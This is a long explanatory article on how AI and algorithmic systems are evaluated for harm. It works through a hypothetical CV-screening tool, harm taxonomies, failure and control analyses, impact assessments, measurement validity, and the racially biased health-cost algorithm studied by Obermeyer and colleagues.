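# Evaluating AI systems and algorithms to identify potential harms

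## What evaluating an AI system for harm involves

Evaluating an AI system for harm means systematically finding out who the system could hurt, how, and how often. The systems range from a formula that ranks loan applicants to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The evaluators may be the engineers who built the system or civil rights groups with no inside access. Harm here means a setback to a person, group or society that the system causes or contributes to. The definition includes contributing because an AI system rarely does damage alone. Somebody has chosen where to use it, and somebody usually acts on its output.

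A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. An employer receives 1,000 applications for a batch of similar jobs and buys a CV-screening tool that scores each application from 0 to 100. The 160 applicants with the highest scores get interviews, and the other 840 get an automatic rejection.

### The model and the system around it

In this example, the model is the part that turns the text of a CV into a score. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent distinction between "AI model" and "AI system". They propose one for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models,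 an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, the software that extracts text from an uploaded CV and the cut-off at 160 are part of the system but not the model.

Even this boundary is rather narrow for questions of harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI, uses the safety engineer's definition of a system as any set of components that act together towards a common goal, and it counts people as components. In this wider sense, an AI system is a model or algorithm together with the data, people and procedures through which it affects the world, including the recruiter who skims the shortlist.

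*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a dispute that shows why the boundary matters. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used 80% because it was the default. Which threshold was fairer to test depends on how police forces actually set it, and studying the model alone could not reveal that.

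### Failure, hazard and harm

Suppose the text extractor garbles a strong candidate's two-column CV and drops half of her work history. This is a failure, meaning that the system does not operate as its developer or user intended. Her score falls below the cut-off, nobody opens her file, and she loses an interview she would otherwise have had. The lost interview is the harm, and the hazard is the condition that made it possible, namely an extractor that cannot handle two columns in a process where no human checks the rejections. If a recruiter read every rejected CV, the same failure might take up some of the employer's time without harming the candidate.

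Sources define "hazard" differently. *From Silos to Systems* defines it as a state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments for advanced AI, defines it as a "potential source of harm" and uses a separate term, "hazardous event", for the event itself. In the OECD explainer *Name it to tame it*, an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an "AI incident", which is an event that did lead to harm. The event sense suits people who collect reports of what went wrong, but the condition sense is more useful to people who test a system before launch, since they can look for a condition and remove it before anything has happened. Risk is a separate term, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability of a harm combined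 with its severity.

An AI system can also cause harm without malfunctioning, so an evaluator who looks only for malfunctions will miss some harms. For example, if past recruiters favoured men, a hiring tool that learned from their decisions and reproduces them accurately may be working exactly as its developer intended.

### Five categories of harm

*Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) offers a widely applicable guide to what an evaluator should look for. It sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, into five categories.

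Allocative harm is the first kind that comes to mind with the screening tool. It occurs when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups in areas that affect their material well-being. Shelby and colleagues reviewed literature describing systems that wrongly denied people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages.

A system causes representational harm when it portrays people in a way that reinforces the subordination of a social group. In one case, online searches for first names associated with Black people returned a greater share of adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. Such adverts repeat an association between Black people and crime, even if the person searching loses nothing.

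Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Speech recognition is the standard example. One comparison found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. As a result, Black speakers have to repeat themselves or change how they talk.

Interpersonal harm occurs when technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control over their own life. In a case quoted by Shelby and colleagues, a woman left a controlling partner, who then began turning up where she was. Her car's air conditioning switched off while she was driving, and customer support helped her discover that a second person was connected to the car through its app. Nothing in the account suggests that the app had malfunctioned.

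Social system harm, the last category, affects institutions, culture or the environment, and often builds up without any single identifiable incident. For example, automated accounts that post in bulk can create a false impression of broad agreement and sway votes, though no individual reader could show an injury.

The categories overlap. If an employer uses speech recognition to assess video applications, a poor transcript is a quality-of-service harm that can become an allocative one. Some categories also have firmer support in the literature than others. Shelby and colleagues found strong agreement on the definitions of the first three, but developed the interpersonal and social system categories during their own sorting of harms. Physical injury, which is first on the OECD's list of harms, appears in this scheme as a sub-type of diminished health and well-being, within interpersonal harm.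 Someone evaluating a driverless car or a medical device would want to place it higher.

### The screening tool in numbers

An evaluator uses categories to decide what kind of harm to look for, and rates to measure how often it occurs. Four rates are common in work on systems that make decisions. Suppose the evaluator knew which of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and there were 200 of them. The tool advanced 160 applicants, of whom 120 were qualified and 40 were not, so it rejected 80 qualified people.

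The selection rate is the share of applicants who are shortlisted. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who are. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. Suppose also that 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and that one in five applicants in each group is qualified.

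| Rate | Fraction | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | advanced / all applicants | 160/1,000 = 16% | 120/600 = 20% | 40/400 = 10% |
| True positive rate | qualified and advanced / all qualified | 120/200 = 60% | 84/120 = 70% | 36/80 = 45% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and advanced / all unqualified | 40/800 = 5% | 36/480 = 7.5% | 4/320 = 1.25% |
| Precision | qualified and advanced / all advanced | 120/160 = 75% | 84/120 = 70% | 36/40 = 90% |

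The split columns show a problem between groups that the column for everyone does not. A qualified man has a 70% chance of an interview, while a qualified woman has a 45% chance. Precision is higher for women, which is consistent with the tool holding them to a higher standard, since the women who meet it will more often be qualified. A vendor could still quote the higher precision as a sign that the tool serves women well.

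The rates also require different information. To compute the selection rate, an evaluator needs only the tool's own records, plus each applicant's sex to split the rate by sex. Computing precision requires knowing whether the applicants who were advanced were suited to the job, which interviews and later job performance may partly show. The true and false positive rates require knowing this about the rejected applicants as well, and the employer never sees how they would have performed.

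All four describe a single moment in hiring, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" view. They cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants through to a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. A hiring process could therefore remain unequal even if its screening tool had equal rates for every group.

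### Forms of evaluation and who runs them

An impact assessment is a structured account, usually written before launch, of whom a system may affect and how. An audit examines a particular system against a stated question or standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets evaluators compare systems. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully. In a field study, researchers observe a system where people use it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes a field study in a hospital that showed how much depended on the nurses who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on.

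People use these names loosely. As Vecchione and colleagues complain, almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, whereas Bengio and colleagues reserve the word in their glossary for a formal review of compliance with standards, policies or procedures. "Red teaming" is also ambiguous, since it can mean looking for unforeseen harms or testing whether known safeguards hold. Bogen points out that the first aim calls for a broad mix of testers with few constraints, and the second for specialists. It is safer to ask what question an exercise was meant to answer than to rely on its label.

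It also helps to know who ran an evaluation. Evaluators are usually divided into first parties (the developer or the organisation using the system), second parties (firms under contract to it) and third parties (outsiders with more independence). Developers have the best access and can test a product before anyone else knows it exists. But they also choose the questions, and Bogen cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests. Hiring a firm does not fully solve these problems. HireVue, which sells AI assessments of job candidates, engaged the auditing company ORCAA, then required a legal agreement for access to the report. The report did not state how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were characterised. Third parties can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they may be limited to what they can observe from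 outside.

### From paired testers to frontier models

The methods used to evaluate AI systems for harm predate the systems themselves. In the 1940s and 1950s, Vecchione and colleagues write, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. They had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they had to rely on persuasion. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person audits, carried out with community groups, which exposed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers. These audits were built around the paired test, in which two testers who are alike except in one attribute, such as race, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many visits. Research on hiring later moved from live testers to written applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, answered more than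 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious CVs each and found that Black applicants were markedly less likely to hear back. In 2014, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms in a similar way, and researchers went on to study online platforms with programs that posed as users. With the arrival of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, evaluation widened from whether a system treats similar people alike to what it might be capable of. OpenAI told its red teamers for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explore its capabilities and assess novel risks, and the US AI Safety Institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year to test models before release. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents setting out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable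 models.

### The order of the steps

Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 audit tools, divided an audit into seven stages, which Kun summarises: discovering harms, settling the principles and norms to apply, gathering information through access that the developer provides, gathering it from outside, analysing performance, communicating the results, and advocating change. The two information-gathering stages are partly alternatives, since an auditor who cannot query a system directly has to collect evidence of its behaviour in other ways. The sequence presupposes a system already in use. A developer or a careful buyer can start sooner, and for the screening tool the work would run roughly like this:

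1. List the people the tool could affect and the ways it could hurt them, including people who never apply because of it.
2. Choose a measurement for each harm that matters, and decide before testing what result would be cause for concern.
3. Test the tool, on past applications or on CVs written for the purpose, and compare the results across groups.
4. Keep watching once real applicants and recruiters are using it.
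5. Work out what the results can support, given what the tests covered and what they left out.
6. Report the findings to people with the power to change the tool or withdraw it.

The first two steps are easy to rush. Bogen warns against choosing a specific metric too early, because a narrow definition of impact can hide important concerns. For example, an employer that began with selection rates by sex might never learn about the two-column CVs. The last step should lead back to the earlier ones. Kun notes that the seven stages do not explicitly include updating the AI, although the purpose of accountability is change. Once the employer has changed the model, the cut-off or the recruiters' instructions, the old figures no longer describe the tool, so the tests need repeating.

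## Listing the harms a system could cause

An evaluator can only test for harms that somebody has thought of, so evaluation starts with a list of possible harms. A useful entry states who could be hurt, what in the system could cause it, and what the harm would be. "Bias" alone is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether applicants with two-column CVs lose interviews because the extractor drops half the page.

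The best time to list the harms is before anyone has built the system. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, point out that ethical problems are very hard to fix once a model exists, and that trying to fix a bias later sometimes makes it worse. Four starting points are common: the people a system affects, the parts that could fail, the way people and software control one another, and the record of past harm. Each tends to turn up harms that the others miss.

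### Uses and affected people

Listing harms starts with listing the system's uses, including those nobody planned. An experienced practitioner interviewed for *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) distinguished three kinds: appropriate use, unsupported use, which the designers never intended, and malicious misuse. Shortlisting applicants is an appropriate use of the CV-screening tool. Using old scores to decide on promotions is an unsupported use, and it harms employees who thought the tool would no longer affect them once they were hired. An applicant who hides keywords in white text is misusing the tool.

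The next step is to identify the people the system could affect. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or feel its effects immediately, while indirect stakeholders are connected to direct stakeholders or belong to a wider community. For a hiring system, Buçinca and colleagues listed the applicant, other and future applicants, the hiring manager, the company and its HR team, the system's developers, the applicant's family and friends, and the demographic groups that applicants identify with.

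An ethical matrix, a grid that ethicists first used to assess biotechnology in food production, has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of system behaviour. For a hiring tool, the cell for an applicant who is wrongly rejected is easy to fill in, but the cell for one who is wrongly advanced takes more thought. That applicant might leave a secure job for one he cannot do and lose the new job within months. A list that began with rejected candidates would probably omit this harm. One of the answers that Buçinca and colleagues collected describes a similar case, in which the narrator expects to be dismissed soon after being hired and then to struggle to regain unemployment benefits.

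### Parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the 1940s, starts from the components. For each one, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and what checks already exist. The analyst then scores severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them to get a risk priority number. A row for the screening tool, with illustrative scores, might look like this:

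| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Text extractor |
| Failure mode | Drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV |
| Effect | A qualified applicant falls below the cut-off and loses an interview |
| Cause | The extractor handles only single-column pages reliably |
| Existing check | None, since nobody opens rejected CVs |
| Severity | 7 |
| Occurrence | 5 |
| Difficulty of detection | 9 |
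| Risk priority number | 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 |

Much of that total comes from the detection score. If the employer compared the number of words in each file with the number extracted, and sent mismatches to a recruiter, the score might drop from 9 to 2 and the total to 70, even though the extractor would still fail as often. Checking the other components could reveal a step that merges two applicants with the same name, or a date reader that counts "2019–present" as no experience. People imagining the lives of stakeholders are unlikely to think of such mundane faults.

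Multiplying the scores can mislead because they are ranks, and an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. A failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets the same total as one scored 2, 5 and 4, though the first might ruin somebody's livelihood. Analysts therefore often review the most severe failures separately, whatever their totals. Better scoring cannot capture harms that occur without a failure. A tool that reproduces past recruiters' preference for men, for example, has no failed component to enter in the table. Buçinca and colleagues preferred the ethical matrix partly because failure analysis covers only the system.

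### Unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards (conditions, not events) that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what. Each controller acts on a controlled process, receives feedback from it, and relies on a model of its current state, which for a human controller is what the person believes about the process.

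In the screening example, the HR manager is a controller, the flow of applicants is the process, and the cut-off is a control action. The analyst checks each control action against four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the cut-off |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when action is needed | The manager switches the cut-off off in a busy week. Recruiters read CVs in order of arrival until time runs out, and never reach the late ones. |
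| The controller acts when the action is unsafe | The manager applies the cut-off to apprenticeships, and school-leavers with no work history fall below it. |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager applies it before the closing date, and strong later applicants find the interview slots taken. |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The manager keeps the limit at 160 after the company opens more posts, so qualified people get rejections while posts stay empty. |

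Nothing breaks in any of these rows. The last step is to work out why a competent manager would do such things, which depends partly on the feedback the manager gets. The manager sees how the interviews go, and three-quarters of the people interviewed are qualified, so the tool seems to work. But the manager hears nothing about the 80 qualified people the tool rejected, and so could stay confident in it however many people it wrongly rejected. A list of components or stakeholders would not readily explain why. Having recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs each week would supply the missing feedback.

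The method does not produce probabilities, and the results depend on what the analyst puts in the diagram. An analyst who leaves appeals out of it may never notice that applicants have no way to appeal.

### Taxonomies and past incidents

An evaluator can use a taxonomy as a set of prompts, going through the five categories of harm from Shelby and colleagues and asking how the tool might cause each. The sub-types are often more helpful than the categories. For example, one sub-type of representational harm is denying people the opportunity to identify themselves. An employer that wants to check its screening tool for bias, but has no data on applicants' sex, might guess it from their first names. The check would then cause this harm itself, and an analyst looking for faults in the screening could easily overlook it.

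Incident records add real cases to the list. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which journalism professionals maintain. Saxena and colleagues combined cases from both with cases from academic taxonomies, then merged similar reports, which left 261 distinct cases of harm.

Cases from other fields can suggest harms to list. In August 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to predict grades for school-leaving exams that the pandemic had cancelled. Buçinca and colleagues recount that about 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and that poorer students were affected most. The government retracted the grades after protests, but by then students were scrambling for university places and universities were struggling with unexpected admission numbers. This suggests adding late correction to the screening tool's list of harms. An employer that discovers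 the two-column fault after making offers must either leave the rejected applicants with nothing or withdraw offers from people who may already have resigned from other jobs.

Incident databases only include harms that somebody noticed. A job applicant who never learns that a system lost half her CV will not report it. Taxonomies of harms also have gaps, and Bogen warns that organisations may use an established taxonomy to justify not looking for other harms.

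### Candidates from models, crowds and students

Filling in an ethical matrix by hand takes time and imagination. AHA!, a tool built by Buçinca and colleagues, automates part of the work. The user describes a system and chooses the behaviours of concern. A language model (GPT-3 in the study) proposes stakeholders, and the tool writes a short vignette for each cell, addressed to "you" and ending in an unfinished sentence. For example, you are an applicant, the system wrongly finds you unqualified, and you may be harmed because... Crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete the sentence. Five scenarios, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis, yielded 4,113 completions.

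The researchers classed only 7% of these harms as not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense. That figure is somewhat low because the team had already flagged about 40% of the crowd's answers as spam or poor work and collected replacements. A harm counted as meaningful if it made sense in the scenario, so the label is little guide to how likely the harm is.

For hiring, the crowd produced an average of 11.1 distinct kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 produced 10.9, and the two together produced 13.6. Some of the gain must come from volume, because the combined pool had six completions per cell instead of three. But across all scenarios, the two sources also emphasized different harms, with crowd workers writing more about legal, reputational and representational harms, and GPT-3 more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being. In hiring alone, this difference was weaker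 and could have been chance (p = 0.09).

The kind of error in the scenario also affected which harms were listed. Scenarios in which a toxic language detector missed cases elicited more representational harms, while those in which it made false accusations elicited more allocative ones. Describing repeated errors instead of a single one made no detectable difference, possibly because the wording barely changed.

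Nine responsible AI professionals, seven of them from one large technology company, then brainstormed harms for a scenario and looked through AHA!'s results. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One, considering a content moderation system, had forgotten the human moderators. Some worried, mainly that somebody would have to read hundreds of candidates to find the ones worth acting on, and that teams might paste the output into a form without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has made its own list. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-3, so the comparison with the crowd is dated. They probably also make the reading problem worse, because they produce more candidates for less money. The interviews had no comparison group, so controlled experiments are still needed to test whether tools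 like this lead practitioners to write better lists.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use a similar matrix but trace harms back to biases that enter at different stages of development. They distinguish five:

- Representation bias, such as training data with few CVs from women.
- Measurement bias, such as treating unbroken employment as a sign of ability.
- Algorithmic bias, such as a model too simple to handle unusual careers.
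- Evaluation bias, such as testing the tool on CVs unlike those it will receive.
- Deployment bias, such as letting a tool designed to assist recruiters reject people by itself.

Tantalaki and colleagues describe ECHO as participatory, but the participants were 251 students at two European universities, not people recruited for their experience of the systems in question. Most had technical backgrounds. After an hour's lecture, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. Some of the students will have applied for jobs, but they were guessing when they answered for a developer or a company.

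Lost opportunity was the most common choice for job applicants overall, and 72% picked it in the evaluation bias scenario. The less obvious answers are more useful for building a list. In the deployment bias scenario for developers, 56% thought that the developers themselves could lose agency or control. These percentages are uncertain because each scenario had only about 16 answers. The choice of harms did not differ between biases at the usual 5% significance level for any of the four hiring stakeholders, and the researchers used a looser threshold of 10%. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. Still, a developer who knows that the training data is limited can use such a matrix for ideas about whom that might hurt.

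### How wide to look

Even a modest tool can have a very long list of possible harms, and evaluators cannot study every harm in the same way. Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, describes four scopes of inquiry.

An exploratory inquiry does not start from a fixed list of harms. For the screening tool, it might consist of open-ended interviews with job seekers and recruiters. It suits new or general-purpose technology whose harms are poorly understood, and older fields where standard methods were settled too early and leave out the people affected. It is hard to tell when such an inquiry has done enough, so an organisation can steer it away from awkward subjects.

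A structured inquiry works through a taxonomy or a list of rights. It suits large groups that need to divide up work or compare results. At the DEFCON hacker conference, for example, organisers of a public red-teaming exercise gave testers 21 predefined categories.

A focused inquiry examines one harm with several methods. It is useful when a harm looks serious but no single number can measure it. To study whether the screening tool disadvantages women, an evaluator might compare selection rates, interview recruiters about how they use the scores, and examine where the training CVs came from. This takes time and a mix of specialists.

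A specific inquiry applies one metric or requirement, such as the ratio between groups' selection rates that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. It fits when people agree on what the harm is, can measure it validly, and need a result that will lead to action. Gender Shades, a study of commercial face analysis, measured error rates by gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit that narrow approach with prompting three major providers to reduce the disparities. For a new system, it usually makes sense to start with a broad search for harms, then narrow it, and broaden it again if the system's use changes.

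### Whether the plan can work

Some harms on a list point to a problem with the whole idea for a system. Saxena and colleagues compare how well a model must perform a task to be useful without doing harm with how well it can realistically perform. They call a large shortfall an AI mismatch. They studied 774 cases (the 261 cases of harm plus widely used applications and industry case studies) and derived seven three-by-three grids.

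Three of the grids record the main judgements: whether expected performance is good enough, whether it will differ between groups where that matters, and how serious the errors would be. The other four help a team fill these in by covering data quality, important factors missing from the data, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily somebody can detect and repair an error.

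Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrate the comparison. Both use public administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Errors can separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger, so the task needs excellent performance. But the records are patchy and biased, and they omit much of what a welfare worker would notice. Hello Baby looks for parents of newborns who might want support, which they are free to decline. A mistaken flag leads to an unnecessary offer, and families that the model misses can still use services open to everyone, so moderate performance is enough.

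The same reasoning applies to the screening tool, which finds only 60% of qualified applicants. That is poor for a system that rejects people automatically. Suppose instead that recruiters read every CV and the tool picked out some of their rejections for a second look. An applicant it missed would be no worse off than without the tool, as long as recruiters still read as carefully as before. The employer would save much less labour, which is probably why it would prefer the first design.

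Saxena and colleagues tried the grids on six existing systems, including these two. This shows that the grids can help explain a failure, but a team using them on a new idea would have to estimate performance without knowing the outcome.

### Impact assessments and what they miss

An impact assessment turns the list of harms into a formal record. Assessors document the plan, compare its likely effects with what would happen without it, and assign responsibility for those effects. *Assembling Accountability*, from the US research institute Data & Society, examines five established kinds of impact assessment, including environmental and privacy assessments, and identifies ten components they share: a source of legitimacy, an accountable actor and a forum that judges it, a triggering event, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, a definition of impacts, and redress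 for harms.

In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum planned dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming, which triggered an environmental assessment under federal law. The company hired consultants, who surveyed the soil, water, wildlife and historic remains and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no construction. The Bureau of Land Management published the results, invited public comments and decided whether to grant the permit. An employer that assesses its own screening tool may also have a method and an assessor, but no outside body that can refuse permission to use the tool. Data & Society argues that a voluntary assessment like this may be useful but does not amount to accountability.

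Its more basic objection is that measured impacts are different from the harms people suffer. In a hiring system, the impact might be different error rates for men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. Institutions need measurable impacts to compare options and act, but once they choose a measure, they can easily lose sight of harms it doesn't capture.

In 2018, under international pressure over its role in violence in Myanmar, Facebook hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights there. BSR interviewed about 60 affected people and other stakeholders, and its report described effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. More than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, but according to Data & Society the report never used the word "refugee" or a synonym. It referred to people driven from their homes only as "rights holders".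 The rights framework was still of some use, since BSR used it to recommend changes, including a separate human rights policy for the company.

Data & Society proposes that assessors identify harms before choosing measurements. Assessors should also involve a wide range of people, compensate them where appropriate, and keep a channel open for reporting harms that the assessment missed. An outside forum needs enough power to demand changes.

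The institute's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, launched in May 2023, has tested the participatory part. Its first three pilots dealt with city government in San José, support for people facing gender-based violence in South Africa, and a commercial wellness service in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that people directly affected by the systems raised concrete risks that developers could act on, and did not need technical expertise to challenge a system.

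Organising this was difficult. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, an account of the early fieldwork, describes a product that changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop, and partners who lost their jobs during a project. Almost every pilot took far longer than planned. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a trial of automated surveillance of homelessness in San José. The city's privacy office was already working with the lab to get community groups' views on the trial when press coverage provoked a fierce public reaction.

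The lab's work has since led to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), produced with the GovAI Coalition. The toolkit guides government staff through identifying and consulting affected groups before they adopt a system. The evidence for the approach comes mostly from the organisation that designed it, and it covers what participants say more than whether harm fell afterwards. The lab often had no final say over a system, and its staff worried that they might be lending approval to something harmful. But some partners said that having outsiders present had allowed them to slow an assessment down or say no.

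## Turning a harm into a measurement

To find out how often a listed harm happens, an evaluator needs something to count. The evaluator has to decide what exactly the harm is, which observable sign of it to count, what result would be cause for concern, what data to collect, and how to score the data. A poor choice on any of these can ruin construct validity, which is the degree to which the resulting number captures what it is said to measure.

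An evaluator could measure the effect of a two-column layout by formatting each of 500 past CVs in one column and in two, keeping the words identical. They could then run both versions through the screening tool and count how often the layout alone changes whether an applicant makes the cut-off.

| Decision | Choice for the screening tool | How validity could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | An applicant loses an interview because of page layout | The definition leaves out people whose scanned CVs the extractor cannot read at all |
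| Choose an indicator | The two versions of a CV fall on opposite sides of the cut-off | The extractor garbles both versions of some CVs, so both fail and the test counts no harm |
| Set a threshold | More than 1 CV in 100 changes sides | The evaluator picked 1 in 100 because the previous tool met it |
| Collect data | 500 CVs from last year | The employer kept only the CVs of people it interviewed, so the worst-affected applicants are missing |
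| Score | A script compares the results | The script compares average scores, which hardly move when a few applicants lose a lot |

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, which borrows its framework from the social sciences, that evaluators of AI systems often build a test for a broad idea such as "stereotyping" without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, gave crowd workers only a high-level definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a factually true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

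Wallach and colleagues illustrate the longer route with the example of text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists linguistic patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur in a system's output. The evaluator decides who or what will do the counting only after these steps. One reason to keep the definition separate is that more members of the groups can dispute a list of patterns than could dispute a classifier's code.

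The paper describes seven kinds of evidence about validity, which for this example would work as follows:

- Face validity: does the measure look reasonable? A colleague might notice that the patterns omit common slurs.
- Content validity: does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? Disabled people might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational".
- Convergent validity: does it agree with an established measure of the same thing or something similar?
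- Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other things? If it closely tracks hostile text in general, it may be measuring hostility.
- Hypothesis validity: does it confirm what people already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of complaints?
- Predictive validity: does it predict something related, such as whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups?
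- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? A company that suppresses all flagged text might block replies to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

### Medical costs in place of illness

The best-known failure of an indicator comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who most need the help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm turned each patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme,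 and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because insurers have good cost data, sicker people usually cost more to treat, and saving money was one of the programme's aims.

The algorithm would pass an accuracy check that compared predicted costs with actual costs. Around the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Patients with the same score therefore had roughly the same costs regardless of race, a property called calibration.

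The researchers then made the same comparison with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss conditions in people who see doctors less often, but blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

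The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. It was "competently predicting the wrong thing", as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) put it in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

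To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A new target would achieve less than Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest when they attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance. The researchers also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled their share but left it well short of the simulation's 46.5%.

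Doctors' judgement only slightly raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if places had gone at random to people with similar scores. Changing the algorithm's target had a larger effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, this excess fell by 84%.

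A CV-screening tool could have the same fault if it predicted managers' ratings of employees, which may be biased. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit name a system's proxies (the measurable quantities that stand in for what matters) and explain why they represent the goal.

### What published measures cover

Evaluators can choose from many existing measures instead of inventing their own. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 articles, mostly in computing. It linked each measure to the part of the system it examines, the attribute it quantifies, the hazard that a bad value would signal, and the harm that could follow. For example, HONEST is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It examines the system's output and quantifies how harmful the text is. The hazard is that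 users encounter such text, and the paper classed the resulting damage to well-being as interpersonal harm.

About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and fairness alone accounted for 46%. Most assessed a single component: 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output. Few measures assessed a whole system, and those mainly concerned its energy use.

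The measures seem more evenly spread when sorted into the five categories of harm from Shelby and colleagues, but the two largest categories had large gaps. Interpersonal harm had 231 measures and social system harm had 205, while quality-of-service harm had only 53. No interpersonal measure dealt with technology-facilitated violence, such as stalking someone through a car's app. The social system measures covered only environmental damage and whether people could understand a system, so none would detect automated accounts swaying an election.

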